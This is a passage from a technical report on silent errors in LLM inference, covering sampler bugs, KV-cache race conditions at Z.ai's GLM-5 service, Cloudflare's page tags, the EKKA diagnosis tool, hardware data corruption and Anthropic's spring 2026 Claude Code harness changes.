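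Top-k code can also fail without a compiler bug. A developer of llama.cpp, a popular open-source engine for running models on one's own computer, found such a fault by reading the code. According to the note on the repair, llama.cpp's *vulkan*, the fault appeared when several tokens tied for the last place in the top k. The program could then write out extra copies of the tied value in place of other entries. Rounding to bf16 would make the conditions for such a bug more common, because it turns near-ties into exact ties.

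Linda-Stadter (2026), in *fix*, a proposed change to the kernel library FlashInfer, described another arithmetic error. The code located each request's scores by multiplying the request's place in the batch, counting from zero, by the vocabulary size. It stored the result in 32 bits, which can hold numbers up to 4,294,967,295. With a vocabulary of 131,072 tokens, the result for the 32,769th request is one more than that, so it silently wraps around to zero. The program would then choose that request's tokens from the scores of the first request in the batch. Few chat services run batches this large, but a test with a small batch would not reveal the error.

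### What the text looks like without its best token

The earlier example, "The capital of France is", shows what a lost top token does to an answer. If the sampler loses "Paris", the other three tokens add up to only 0.10, and it rescales them to sum to one:

| Token | Normal | "Paris" lost |
|---|---|---|
| Paris | 0.90 | out |
| located | 0.06 | 0.60 |
| the | 0.03 | 0.30 |
| Lyon | 0.01 | 0.10 |
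| *Greedy choice* | *Paris* | *located* |

Greedy decoding now picks "located" every time. People often set the temperature to zero because they want the most reliable answer, but with this fault, that setting gives them no chance of getting the right token.

With random sampling, the bug also affects the least likely tokens. At Anthropic's usual top-p threshold of 0.99, a working sampler keeps "Paris", "located" and "the", whose probabilities add up to 0.99, and removes "Lyon". Without "Paris", "located" and "the" make up only 0.90 of the remaining probability, so the sampler also keeps "Lyon", raising the chance of this wrong answer from zero to 10 percent.

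Removing a token whose probability is *p* multiplies the probability of every other token by 1/(1 − *p*). If the most likely token has a probability of 0.2, losing it raises the others by a quarter, and the result is a slightly different choice of words. If it has a probability of 0.999, the others rise a thousandfold. The fault therefore does the most harm where the model is most confident, such as at the next digit of a sum, the closing bracket of a function or the second half of a name, where usually only one token is right.

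Losing the most likely token at one step does not always ruin the answer. "The capital of France is located" can continue "in the north of the country, in Paris", and Anthropic observed that Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. "The capital of France is Lyon" is harder to recover from, because the wrong word is now part of the text the model uses to compute every later token.

### Codex answers that switched to Korean

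In October 2025, while investigating Codex, OpenAI found a fault in token selection that also produced foreign-language text, but through a different mechanism. The same investigation led the company to remove some older hardware.

Codex uses a form of *constrained sampling*, in which the engine blocks every token that would break a required format and the sampler chooses from the rest. For example, if a program needs an answer in JSON, a standard format for structured data, the engine can block any token that would make the JSON invalid. Tibo reported a subtle bug in OpenAI's version that made the token sequence "out-of-distribution for the model", meaning unlike its training data. The team later confirmed that the bug could explain complaints about answers that switched language in the middle. It estimated that the bug had affected fewer than 0.25 percent of sessions, and a fix was due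 within days.

OpenAI didn't explain how the sequence became abnormal. One known cause of abnormal sequences is an unusual split of a word into tokens. For example, a vocabulary may contain the token "Paris" as well as the tokens "Par" and "is". If a constraint wrongly blocks "Paris", the sampler can still spell the word with the other two. The text looks the same, but the word rarely or never appeared in that form in the model's training data, so the model's next-token predictions become less reliable.

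In the report's sample answer, Codex explains in good English where a program calls a certain function, and concludes that the function is used only to set up demonstration data. In the last sentence, Codex switches to Korean and advises changing the set-up code to call a different command directly if the function is removed. The sentence is grammatical and relevant, so an English speaker could translate it and use the advice.

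Claude's stray Thai greeting was unrelated to the answer around it, as one would expect if the fault had corrupted the probabilities themselves. In the Codex case the output changed language but stayed on topic, so the model seems to have been working properly on an odd input. Both companies' users would have reported the same symptom, foreign characters in an English answer, and an engineer who had dealt with one bug could easily have looked in the wrong place for the other.

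### The ChatGPT gibberish of February 2024

In an older, conspicuous case of such a fault, ChatGPT began to produce nonsense on 20 February 2024. Inquirer Technology's *ChatGPT cranks out gibberish for hours* (2024) reported nonexistent words and incomplete sentences. One answer quoted in Popular Science's *ChatGPT has been generating bizarre nonsense (more than usual)* (2024) included the phrases "glad your clickies" and "a mind-ocean jello type".

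OpenAI's incident report *Unexpected responses from ChatGPT* (2024) describes a bug that an "optimization to the user experience" introduced in the step where the model chooses the numbers that stand for tokens. The model "chose slightly wrong numbers", producing word sequences that made no sense. OpenAI also reported that inference kernels gave incorrect results in certain GPU configurations, but did not name the kernels or configurations, or describe the optimisation.

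The quoted sentence still has the shape of a question, with a verb and an object in roughly their usual English positions. That looks more like a sampler drawing from too far down the list of likely tokens, as it would at a very high temperature. Taken literally, the explanation would mean that ChatGPT returned tokens whose numbers were close to the right ones. But the numbering of a vocabulary has little to do with meaning. Token 5,001 might be "river" and token 5,002 "tax", so a slightly wrong number would give an unrelated word. The phrase about wrong numbers may just be a simplification for the public.

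OpenAI reported that it had identified the issue seven minutes after announcing that it was investigating. It moved to monitoring after 79 minutes, and said ChatGPT was operating normally about seven and a half hours after the first notice.

The cause of the ChatGPT bug resembles that of Anthropic's top-k bug. In both cases, a low-level program was correct on some hardware or settings and wrong on others, and a change meant as an improvement brought the fault into production. The symptoms were very different. ChatGPT's "mind-ocean jello" answer was too obviously wrong to be mistaken for a slight drop in quality.

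### Errors that leave fluent text

The more visible faults did not last as long. OpenAI ended ChatGPT's gibberish in under eight hours, and Anthropic's Opus 4.1 users had corrupted answers for 56.5 hours. The top-k bug, for which Anthropic gives no example of an obvious symptom, lasted about nine days on Haiku 3.5 and probably 17 on Opus 3. Visibility can't fully explain the difference. The ChatGPT fault affected many users at once, and the corrupted configuration stayed on Sonnet 4 for eight days although it produced the same foreign characters as on Opus 4.1. Opus 3 was also an old model by then, presumably with fewer users to complain. Still, an engineer can act much sooner on a screenshot of Thai in an English answer than on a complaint that the model seems less clever.

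Software can also catch visible errors. A test can send English questions and raise an alarm if the answers contain Thai letters, which is roughly what Anthropic added to its deployment process. A compiler or parser will reject code with a syntax error. These checks need some care because an answer about Thai may properly contain Thai words, and they only catch errors that affect the form of the text.

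Losing the top token often leaves no such sign, because a good language model's second and third choices are usually grammatical too. Suppose a user asks about a poisonous mushroom, and the model has written "This mushroom is". It gives "not" a probability of 0.97, "safe" 0.02 and "highly" 0.01. If the sampler drops "not", "safe" becomes the most likely token, with a probability of 67 percent. The sentence could then read "This mushroom is safe to eat", and the model may well continue as if that were true. The sentence is in the right language and correctly spelled, so it would pass a character test, and only someone who knew about mushrooms could tell it was wrong.

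Even that person could not tell whether the weights or the sampler had caused the mistake. A model's weights sometimes do favor false answers, and a working sampler would also have drawn "safe" once in 50 tries. A faulty sampler differs in how often it draws "safe", which no one can determine from a single answer.

A provider's own description of an error may not help users much. In November 2025 Anthropic announced that a small fraction of outputs from Haiku 4.5, a small model, had been "degraded" for about 20 hours. The notice, copied in IsDown's *Degraded outputs quality from Haiku 4.5* (2025), gives neither a cause nor a symptom. A customer who had used the model that day to sort documents or write code could not have known which results to recheck.

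## Corrupted caches and faulty model code inside the serving engine

Even a correct sampler picks bad tokens if the model's scores are wrong. Faults in the KV cache or the model code can corrupt those scores. During decode, most of the data used to compute them comes from the KV cache, which sits in memory shared by many users' requests. The engine also runs its own version of the model's code, which may differ from the original.

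### How a request reads the wrong data

*LUMEN* (2026), a proposal for recovering from server failures, calls the cache's fixed-size blocks *KV pages*. When a request ends, the engine marks its pages as free but doesn't erase them, because the next request will overwrite them. Until then, a free page still holds the keys and values of someone's earlier conversation.

This allows mistakes about page ownership and timing, neither of which causes a crash. If the engine's table points a request to a page that now belongs to another user, the request reads that user's data. A request can also read old data from the correct page if the new contents have not arrived yet.

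The damage depends on what the page should have contained. In a conversation of 100,000 tokens, losing 16 tokens of small talk may change nothing, but if those tokens held a price or a file name, the model continues without it or with something else in its place.

*Continuous Discovery of Vulnerabilities in LLM Serving Systems with Fuzzing* (2026) produced this effect on purpose. Fuzzing means feeding a program many varied inputs to provoke faults. The study's fuzzing tool, GRIEF, had found a bug in how a serving engine reuses cached data. The researchers then gave the engine problems from GSM8K, a set of school-level maths questions with known answers, and from a harder version of it. They ran each problem ten times alone, ten times beside an ordinary request, and ten times beside a request built to trigger the bug.

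The comparison ruled out random variation and ordinary server sharing as causes of the wrong answers, which only the trigger request produced. In some cases, the stale data changed the meaning of a crucial step in the model's reasoning, and the rest of the solution followed from that mistake.

When the researchers reworded the trigger request, the corrupted answer stayed identical to the last bit, so the trigger's wording evidently did not leak into it. The corruption depended on the victim's own prompt and its place in the schedule. An engineer who reran the case under the same schedule would therefore get the same wrong answer every time, and could easily blame the weights.

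### GLM-5 under heavy load

In spring 2026 a fault of this kind affected a large commercial service run by Zhipu AI, a Chinese company that trades abroad as Z.ai. The service sells access for coding agents to GLM-5, the company's open-weight model with 744 billion parameters. The company acknowledged "occasional garbled outputs and unexpected behavior", especially under heavy workloads, in a message to developers quoted on *GLM-5*, a page that collects news about the model. It later explained the causes in a blog post, *Scaling Pain of Coding Agent Serving*. TraeAI's *Scaling Pain* (2026) dates the Chinese version to 30 April.

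According to *Zhipu AI Reveals "Scaling Pain"*, a news account of the post, users reported garbled text, repetition and rare characters during complex coding tasks. The service was handling hundreds of millions of coding-agent calls a day. Engineers could not reproduce the symptoms in a standard environment, which suggested that the weights were fine. When they imitated the live service more closely, changed the ratio of prefill to decode machines and raised the load, three to five requests in every 10,000 went wrong.

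The ratio mattered because GLM-5 ran prefill and decode on separate machines. One reason to separate them is that the two phases make different demands on hardware. *Callo* (2026), which proposes a faster way to handle edited prompts in such systems, adds that a long prefill can delay other users' decoding if both run on the same GPU. With separate machines, though, the decode machine can't continue a request until that request's cache has arrived over the network.

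Z.ai's system sent it by *RDMA* (remote direct memory access), in which one machine's network card writes directly into another machine's memory. This is fast because the receiving machine's processor does not take part, but it also means that software on that machine isn't automatically notified when a write has finished.

The main bug arose when a request ended early, for example because the user cancelled it. The decode machine released the request's memory and gave it to another request, although the prefill machine might still be writing to it. With two requests, A and B, and one slot of memory, the sequence would be:

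| Step | Decode machine | Prefill machine | The slot contains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | reserves the slot for A | starts sending A's cache | part of A |
| 2 | receives a stop command for A and frees the slot | is still sending A's cache | part of A |
| 3 | gives the slot to B | sends B's cache | B |
| 4 | starts writing B's answer | A's last delayed write arrives | B, partly overwritten by A |
| 5 | computes B's next token from the slot | has finished | B, partly overwritten by A |

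User B gets a garbled answer to a normal prompt because user A pressed "stop". If B complains, B's engineers will find that the prompt works when they try it.

The sequence also explains why the fault appeared only under load. A's late write is harmless while the freed slot is empty, and on a quiet server the slot can stay empty for a while. When the server is busy, memory is scarce and the engine reuses the slot almost at once. Transfers probably also take longer when the network is crowded, and impatient users cancel more requests.

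Z.ai fixed the fault by making the decode machine wait for confirmation before it reuses a memory slot. After a stop command, the decode machine now notifies the prefill machine, which confirms that the slot is safe only if none of its writes have started or all of them have finished.

The published failure rates are hard to reconcile. In the stress tests, three to five requests per 10,000 failed, or 0.03 to 0.05 percent, yet the same account gives a rate of just over 0.001 percent before the repair and below 0.0003 percent after it. The stress tests may have used a much heavier load than the live average. Or the later figures may be plain fractions mislabeled as percentages, in which case the repair cut the rate from over ten failures per 10,000 requests to below three. Both readings imply a reduction of at least 70 percent, but for every 100 million calls, the literal percentages mean about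 1,000 failures before the repair, and the plain fractions mean about 100,000.

Someone using a coding agent can easily notice failures even at the stress-test rate. If calls fail independently at a rate of three in 10,000, an agent that makes 500 calls has a 14 percent chance of at least one failure. At a failure rate of 0.001 percent, the chance is 0.5 percent.

### Data that had not finished loading

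In the same investigation, Z.ai also found a timing bug involving HiCache, a feature of SGLang described in LMSYS's *SGLang HiCache* (2025). GPU memory fills up quickly, so HiCache moves some cached data to larger, slower storage, and the engine can load it back when a conversation resumes. The operator can set HiCache to copy everything to the slower storage, copy only frequently used data, or wait until space runs short.

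To reduce the delay from loading the data back, the engine starts computing before the load finishes. This is safe only if each step of the computation waits for the data it needs. Z.ai's system did not guarantee that the data had arrived, so a step could read partly filled memory.

In GLM-5, such an error could also affect which tokens the model attends to. The model uses DeepSeek Sparse Attention, which saves work on long texts by attending to only some of the earlier tokens. A small component called the *indexer* chooses these tokens using its own cache. If that cache isn't ready, the indexer will choose the wrong tokens, and the attention step may then work as designed but on irrelevant parts of the conversation.

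The fix adds a checkpoint just before the indexer, so that computation continues only once the indexer's cache has fully loaded. Other systems have similar rules. According to its documentation, NVIDIA's Dynamo, which serves models across many machines, signals that a block has reached ordinary memory only after the copy from the GPU has finished.

Z.ai's engineers learned from both bugs that prefill was a bottleneck when many agents sent long prompts at once. They therefore designed LayerSplit, in which each GPU stores the cache for only some of the model's layers and broadcasts it to the other GPUs when they need it. With GLM-5.1, this raised throughput by 10 to 132 percent on requests of 40,000 to 120,000 tokens, when 90 percent of the cached data could be reused. The lower pressure on memory should also make rapid reuse of that memory rarer. But LayerSplit broadcasts the cache while the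 indexer is computing, and overlapping data movement with computation had made the HiCache bug possible.

TraeAI's *GLM-5* summarises a report by the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI that names the same two causes. In its headline, QbitAI calls them the secret behind the model's *jiangzhi*, slang for a model becoming less intelligent. Z.ai's users had described the problem in much the same terms as Anthropic's users described an entirely different fault in 2025.

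### An alarm built on speculative decoding

While looking for the bugs, Z.ai's engineers found they could spot bad answers among millions of good ones using statistics from *speculative decoding*, which many services already use for speed.

Speculative decoding uses the arithmetic capacity that decode leaves idle while it waits on memory. A small, fast draft model guesses the next few tokens, and the large model checks all the guesses in a single pass. With greedy decoding, the large model keeps the guesses before the first one that differs from its own choice, and replaces that one with its own token. If every guess matches, it adds one more token from the same pass.

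Suppose the text is "The capital of France", and the draft model guesses "is", "Paris" and "and". If the large model would have written "is Paris, which", it accepts the first two guesses and replaces "and" with a comma, producing three tokens in one pass. *Callo* explains that greedy checking preserves the large model's choices, and that when the service samples, a random acceptance rule preserves the large model's probabilities. A bad draft model therefore slows the service without changing the answers.

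The number of tokens gained per pass is the *acceptance length*. If the draft model proposes *k* tokens and the large model would accept each one with probability *α*, given that it accepted those before it, the average length is

$$1+\alpha+\alpha^2+\dots+\alpha^k$$

The 1 stands for the token that the large model always adds itself. The *acceptance rate* is the share of all proposed tokens that the large model keeps. With three proposed tokens, the figures would be:

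| Chance of accepting each guess | Acceptance length | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.33 | 0.11 |
| 0.80 | 2.95 | 0.65 |
| 0.99 | 3.94 | 0.98 |

The acceptance rate for a healthy answer is normally neither very low nor very high. Z.ai found that garbled text and rare characters came with a very low acceptance length, which pointed to a mismatch in the KV cache. This makes sense if the draft model keeps a separate cache. When only the large model's cache is corrupted, the two models are in effect continuing different texts, so the large model rejects the draft model's guesses. Repetition came with an unusually high acceptance rate, because even a small model can predict the next word once an answer is looping.

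The company's service now monitors both signs. It stops generating if the acceptance length falls below 1.4 in an answer of more than 128 tokens, or if the acceptance rate rises above 0.96. The 128-token minimum presumably prevents a few wrong guesses at the start from stopping an answer. LMSYS (2026) reported acceptance lengths often above five for GLM-5.2, a later model in the series. If GLM-5 behaved at all similarly, 1.4 was far outside the normal range.

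The alarm adds almost no overhead, because the engine has to count accepted tokens anyway. It needs no correct answer to compare against, and it works on every live request, including those that fail only under load. It also makes silent errors visible, because the user gets an interrupted answer instead of a page of nonsense.

But some good answers also have extreme acceptance rates. An agent that copies a long file or prints a table of zeros produces predictable text, so its rate could exceed 0.96. The draft model may also do badly on an unusual language or subject, which would lower the rate. *Zhipu AI Reveals "Scaling Pain"* gives no figure for false alarms, so the effect on users with such tasks is unknown.

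The alarm would also miss small errors. If corrupted data changes one digit in an answer of 1,000 tokens and the rest reads normally, the average barely moves. The thresholds work much better for faults like Z.ai's, which wrecked most of an answer, than for faults like the swapped meaning in the GSM8K experiment.

### Cloudflare's page tags

An operator can also check the bookkeeping itself to catch errors before they affect any text. Cloudflare, which runs open models such as Kimi and GLM in its data centres, built such a check for the KV cache. According to Cloudflare's *Smaller, faster, safer*, hundreds of requests may read and write pages of the same physical cache, and at the company's volumes "even a one-in-a-billion mistake would show up regularly".

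A rough calculation supports this. With pages of 16 tokens, a 1,000-token answer to a prompt of 8,192 tokens requires more than 500,000 page reads, because the engine rereads all the earlier pages to generate each new token. If one read in a billion went to the wrong page, about one such answer in 1,800 would contain an error.

In Cloudflare's system, every page has a tag that changes whenever the engine gives the page to a new request. The server also records which pages and tags belong to each request. Suppose request A has page 7 with tag 41. When A ends and B receives the page, the tag becomes 42. If the engine later tries to read page 7 for A by mistake, the recorded tag doesn't match the current one, and the server aborts the request.

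Cloudflare measured how much the check slowed a mid-sized production model running on two prefill and two decode machines, using prompts of 8,192 tokens and answers of 1,000. With one to eight requests running at once, throughput fell by 0.38 to 0.79 percent, and 95th-percentile request latency rose by 0.42 to 0.80 percent. The engineers ran the check as a separate step for the whole batch because building it into the attention kernel would have created a new timing conflict between groups of threads on the GPU.

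An overhead under 1 percent is very low for protection against answers based on another user's data. However, the published test stops at eight simultaneous requests, while other speed tests in Cloudflare's post go up to 64. Z.ai's experience suggests that cache faults occur mainly on crowded servers, so the overhead there matters most. Operators can turn the check on for individual deployments, and Cloudflare hopes eventually to leave it on everywhere. Cloudflare has not published how often the check has caught anything.

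The tags, as Cloudflare describes them, probably wouldn't have caught either of Z.ai's bugs, because they show only that a request is reading its own page, not that the page holds the right numbers. In the main bug, request B owned its slot, so the tag would have been correct, but a late write from A had corrupted the contents. In the HiCache bug, the engine read the right page too early. To catch the late write, the system would also need to check tags when data arrives, which is difficult with RDMA because it bypasses the receiving processor.

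### Mistakes in the engine's copy of a model

Even when its cache is correct, an engine can produce wrong outputs if its model code is faulty. The developers of an open model usually publish a plain version of its code, often in Hugging Face's Transformers library. This version is slow, so engines such as vLLM and SGLang run their own versions. Their programmers rewrite the model, merging steps and changing the memory layout, and each rewrite can introduce a small difference.

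The 70 resolved bugs that Gu and colleagues analysed show how often this happens. They searched GitHub, where developers work on vLLM and SGLang, for reports marked as bugs that contained words such as "accuracy", "inconsistent" or "garbage". They then read the candidates and the linked code changes, and removed irrelevant ones. This left 48 silent errors in vLLM (33 resolved) and 42 in SGLang (37 resolved).

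Apart from those that lowered benchmark scores, the bugs produced nonsense or endless loops, or gave different results for the same input in different engines or configurations. A few broke the format of JSON or tool calls. The four groups of causes are broad:

| Cause | Examples |
|---|---|
| Engine logic | errors in handling requests asynchronously or in recording GPU operations for replay |
| Model code and settings | wrong architecture, parameters or chat template |
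| Kernels | errors in specialised attention code |
| Numerical precision | rounding errors that build up in bf16 |

A *chat template* is the pattern that turns a conversation into a single text, with markers for each speaker's turn. If the engine uses a slightly wrong one, the model receives a format it rarely or never saw in training. The percentages reported for the four causes don't correspond to whole numbers of bugs out of 70, but they fit a total of 98 labels exactly, so the researchers probably assigned some bugs more than one cause.

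About one label in five concerns only rounding, with no mistake in the program's logic. To fix such a bug, developers have to decide which steps should use the slower, more precise format, as Anthropic did when it moved some operations to fp32.

The Gemma 3 bug that produced the $100 sandwich order was an error in model code. Some of Gemma 3's layers use *sliding-window attention*, in which each token attends only to a fixed number of tokens just before it, while other layers attend to the whole text. An engine has to apply the right window to each layer, and vLLM misused sliding-window attention. A layer with the wrong window attends to too little of the text, or to more than it was trained to handle. This could explain the faulty addition, since the model may have been unable to attend properly to its own earlier steps.

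The older study of 929 bugs covers a wider range because it did not select for silent errors. Liu and colleagues studied the five most popular open-source inference engines by GitHub stars: llama.cpp, vLLM, DeepSpeed, MLC-LLM and TensorRT-LLM. They randomly sampled each engine's reports that had been closed by 1 December 2024, and removed feature requests and user errors. Two researchers developed the categories on half of the bugs, then independently classified the other half. They agreed almost perfectly, with a kappa score (agreement beyond chance, where 1 is complete) of 0.927 for symptoms and 0.873 for causes.

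The study identified 28 root causes. Different teams wrote the engines, but the pattern of symptoms and causes was similar across them, with correlations above 0.5. A company therefore can't expect to avoid these bugs by switching engines, but a test that finds a bug in one engine is worth trying on the others.

Liu and colleagues also suggest that when a test has no single correct answer, it should treat symptoms of unexpected output, such as garbled characters or abnormal length, as warning signs. A test that only checks whether the engine keeps running would miss all of these symptoms, at least two of which GLM-5 users reported.

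Both sets of causes come from closed reports, because only those normally have a known explanation. This probably makes silent errors look easier to solve than they are. A report of a cache fault that appears in one request in 100,000 on a crowded server may stay open for years, or the developers may close it because nobody can reproduce the fault.

### Tracing an error to one component

Developers mostly diagnose these errors by hand. In over 60 percent of the cases that Gu and colleagues studied, they switched settings on and off or wrote a small program to reproduce the fault. In about half, they compared the engine with another one. A drop in a benchmark score does little to locate the fault, since the cause could be in any layer of the model or any part of the engine.

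*EKKA* automates the comparison. It runs the same prompt through the suspect engine and a trusted version of the model, usually from the Transformers library, and records each component's output. It then looks for the first component where the two runs diverge.

Components of the two programs have to be matched before they can be compared, but the programs divide the work differently. Transformers computes attention's queries, keys and values in three separate modules, while vLLM uses one. Modules with the same name can also do different work. Both programs have a `RotaryEmbedding` module for token positions, but the Transformers version only calculates the position values, while the vLLM version also applies them to the data. *EKKA* therefore uses language model agents to read the source code of both programs and work out which parts do the same job.

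The agents also write short programs to convert the recorded numbers to the same shape. In one example, Transformers returns 1,024 numbers per token for the queries and 512 each for the keys and values. The agent joins them end to end to match vLLM's 2,048 numbers. A checking program rejects the result if the shapes still differ.

Even correct programs never agree exactly, because they round in different places. *EKKA* separates rounding from real errors with an *error ratio*:

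$$R=\frac{\lVert X_T-Y_R\rVert_2}{\lVert X_R-Y_R\rVert_2+\epsilon}$$

*X*ₜ is the component's output in the suspect engine, and *X*ᵣ is its output in the reference version, both in a low-precision format such as bf16. *Y*ᵣ is the reference output in full precision, usually fp32. The double bars denote the distance between two lists of numbers, and *ε* is a tiny number that prevents division by zero.

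Suppose the full-precision output is (1, 2) and the reference version in bf16 returns (1.003, 1.996). Rounding alone has moved the output by a distance of 0.005. If the suspect engine returns (0.996, 2.003), it is also 0.005 from the full-precision output, so the ratio of the two distances is 1 and rounding would explain the error. If the engine returns (1.3, 2.4), its distance is 0.5 and the ratio is 100, so something other than rounding is wrong.

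A fixed limit on the difference would not work as well, because some components naturally amplify rounding errors more than others. *EKKA* tracks the ratio across components in the order the model runs them. It identifies the earliest point after which the ratio stays high, since a fault in one layer also corrupts the input to every later layer.

On a benchmark of real silent errors, *EKKA* found the correct cause on its first attempt in 80 percent of cases and within five attempts in 88 percent. It was 24 to 34 percent more accurate than the best existing systems. The average diagnosis cost about $30. *EKKA* also found the causes of four new silent errors in vLLM and SGLang, which the developers confirmed.

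These results are strong, given that developers spent months on Gemma 3. But the method needs a correct reference version, because a mistake in the reference would make a correct engine look faulty. It also covers only model code and kernels, which account for half of the causes in the study. Someone must first notice the problem and supply prompts that reproduce it. *EKKA* would have helped little with the GLM-5 bugs, which did not occur when engineers ran the model alone.

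### Chips that compute wrongly

A processor can return a wrong result without raising an alert, even when the program is correct. This is called *silent data corruption*, and its causes include tiny manufacturing defects and wear. In 2021, engineers at Google and Meta described such processors in their data centres. Meta attributed six of the 419 unexpected interruptions during 54 days of Llama 3 training to silent data corruption.

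Data-centre memory usually has error-correcting codes, which detect and repair bits that change in storage. They give no protection if the arithmetic unit calculates a wrong number, because the memory then stores that number unchanged.

The effect depends on which bit is wrong. In bf16, the number 0.75 consists of one bit for the sign, eight for the exponent and seven for the fraction:

| Bit that flips | 0.75 becomes |
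|---|---|
| Last bit of the fraction | about 0.754 |
| Sign | −0.75 |
| First bit of the exponent | about 2.6 × 10³⁸ |

A changed sign is more dangerous than a tiny or enormous change to a value, because the result is still a number of ordinary size and can shift the model's scores without making the text look broken. A tiny change is indistinguishable from ordinary rounding error, and an enormous one will probably turn the whole answer into nonsense or stop the calculation, so somebody notices.

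During training, a bad value can show up as a crash or in the error curve that engineers monitor, but a model in service has no such curve. A defective chip may fail only at certain temperatures or on certain inputs, which would resemble Anthropic's top-k bug, which appeared or disappeared depending on the surrounding operations. The best clue to a hardware fault is that the errors occur on only one machine. If engineers repeat the calculation on a second chip of the same type, with the same program and batch, and get a different result, a hardware fault becomes the leading explanation.

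### One set of weights on many hosts

Anyone with enough hardware can serve an open-weight model, and customers often choose between several hosts that offer it under the same name. Each host picks its own engine, chips, settings and chat template, so each can have its own bugs. Hosts also make deliberate choices that change the model's numerical results.

Cloudflare says it stores the KV cache for Kimi K2.6 on its decode machines in FP8, an 8-bit format that takes half the memory of bf16. Between 1 and 2, this format can represent only multiples of 0.125, so 1.30 becomes 1.25, while bf16 would store about 1.297. For GLM 5.2, Cloudflare processes the prompt (prefill) with 8-bit weights and generates the reply (decode) with 4-bit weights, so a single answer depends on two versions of the weights.

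The smaller cache lets Cloudflare keep 1.37 million tokens of Kimi conversations in memory, up from 686,000. This raises the number of simultaneous requests from 32 to 64 and lowers the cost per token by roughly 30 percent. The 4-bit weights shrink GLM 5.2 from 705 to 421 gigabytes and speed up decode by 16 to 55 percent.

Cloudflare tested both changes and calls the results "indistinguishable" from the originals. The evidence for this is good for the weights, where the largest drop was 0.83 points on GSM8K. That is 11 questions if Cloudflare used the standard test of 1,319, and chance could easily produce it. For the cache, Kimi's score on MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice test, fell from 80.29 to 79.29. With about 12,000 questions, two independent runs of the same model would differ by that much only about one time in 20. One such result among seven tests isn't surprising, so the drop may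 be chance, but a small loss is also possible. The public benchmarks Cloudflare used also have short questions, and a coarser cache would presumably do the most harm in long conversations.

The weight format can depend on the chip even when a host follows the manufacturer's instructions. NVIDIA's *GLM-5.3/5.2*, a guide to serving two versions of Z.ai's model, uses 4-bit weights and allows up to 500,000 tokens of context in its recipe for the B200 chip, but uses 8-bit weights and allows up to 250,000 tokens in its recipe for the older H200. A customer who changes hosts may get a different weight precision and context limit under nearly the same model name.

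None of these choices is a bug, and a host that tests them carefully may lose almost no quality. But a customer who gets worse answers from one host than from another can't tell whether the cause is lower numerical precision, a wrong chat template or a corrupted cache. This matters to the model's developer too, because users may blame the model for a host's mistakes. Moonshot AI, which develops Kimi, publishes a test that compares other hosts' tool calls with those from its own service. This is one of several ways to check a model from outside.

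## Changes in the product software around the model

Users can get worse answers even when the inference engine computes every token correctly, because the harness supplies most of the prompt, sets how much the model reasons and runs its tools. In spring 2026, three changes to Anthropic's harness led to complaints much like those of the previous summer, although the inference layer was working normally.

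### Three changes to Claude Code

According to Anthropic's April 2026 postmortem, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the changes affected Claude Code, the Claude Agent SDK and Claude Cowork. Each change began on a different date and affected different users, so together they looked like a broad but inconsistent decline in quality.

| Change | Began (2026) | Models | Ended |
|---|---|---|---|
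| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | 7 April for some users, about two weeks later for others |
| Old reasoning cleared on every turn instead of once | 26 March | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | 10 April |
| Length limit added to the system prompt | 16 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 | 20 April |

Only the clearing of old reasoning was a bug in the ordinary sense, where a program does something its programmers didn't intend. Anthropic chose medium effort knowing that answers would get slightly worse. It also chose the length limit, but didn't expect it to reduce quality.

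### The lower default effort

These models write out reasoning before they act, and the effort setting controls how much. Anthropic launched Opus 4.6 in Claude Code in February with effort set to high. Some users found that the model occasionally reasoned for so long that the program seemed frozen. In Anthropic's tests, the model was much faster on most tasks at medium effort and only slightly less intelligent.

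Anthropic disclosed the change in its release notes, *claude-code v2.1.68*, which described medium effort as "the sweet spot between speed and thoroughness". Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team, writing on Hacker News as bcherny, said that the program also showed users a dialog and displayed the effort level the first few times they opened it. One user replied that they had learnt of the new default only when output quality "nosedived", and that they had lost perhaps a day of work as a result. Anthropic made the setting more prominent, but most users stayed on medium.

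Anthropic wrote in its postmortem that it reversed the decision on 7 April. But according to its *Changelog*, that day's change restored high effort only for Team and Enterprise customers and for people using an API key or a cloud platform. Subscribers to Pro and Max, the plans for individuals, got it back in the version described in Anthropic's *claude-code v2.1.117*, released in the week of 20 April. According to the postmortem, the previous version had already resolved all three issues. Max subscribers who never changed the setting therefore spent about seven weeks on medium effort, rather than the five implied by the postmortem.

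### The bug that kept erasing Claude's reasoning

Claude's reasoning normally stays in the conversation history so the model can later see why it made an edit. After an hour without activity, the service no longer has the history's KV cache, so it must process the whole history again when the next message arrives. On Hacker News, Cherny gave the extreme case of a user returning to a 900,000-token conversation. Anthropic wanted to make the first request after a break smaller by leaving out old reasoning.

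Claude Code did this with an API option that Anthropic's *Context editing* documents. The option sets how many recent turns keep their reasoning, and Claude Code set it to one. The turn in progress counts toward that number, so each new user message clears the reasoning from every earlier turn. Claude Code should have sent the option once, after the break, but kept sending it for the rest of the session.

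Suppose a developer is working with Claude on a program that handles dates:

| Turn | The developer's request | Earlier reasoning Claude should see | Earlier reasoning with the bug |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fix the date import | none yet | none yet |
| 2 | Add a test | turn 1 | turn 1 |
| | *80-minute break* | | |
| 3 | Add time zones | none | none |
| 4 | Update the manual | turn 3 | none |
| 5 | Make the functions consistent | turns 3 and 4 | none |

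(The table assumes that reasoning from before the break was to stay cleared, which is the likeliest reading of Anthropic's description.)

Suppose on turn 3 Claude works out that the billing program can't read time zones, and so leaves one function unchanged. On turn 5 it still has the messages, its edits and the command results, but not its earlier reasoning. It can see that the function differs from the others, but not why, unless it gave the reason in a visible reply. It may well "correct" the function and break the billing program. Users had complained of forgetfulness, repetition and odd tool choices, as one would expect from a model without its earlier reasoning.

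The bug could also erase reasoning mid-task. Claude may call many tools during one turn, and its reasoning is kept across those calls because the API treats a tool's result as part of the same turn. But a message the developer types while Claude is still working starts a new turn. If the developer adds "keep the names short" halfway through turn 5, Claude has to finish the task without the reasoning behind the work it has already done.

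Clearing the reasoning also used up tokens, which made resumed sessions more expensive even though the change was meant to make them cheaper and faster. The service can reuse a cached history only up to the first change. If Claude read 50,000 tokens of files on turn 3 after its first piece of reasoning, removing that reasoning on turn 4 means the service has to process those 50,000 tokens again. Anthropic believes this explains separate complaints that usage limits were running out too fast.

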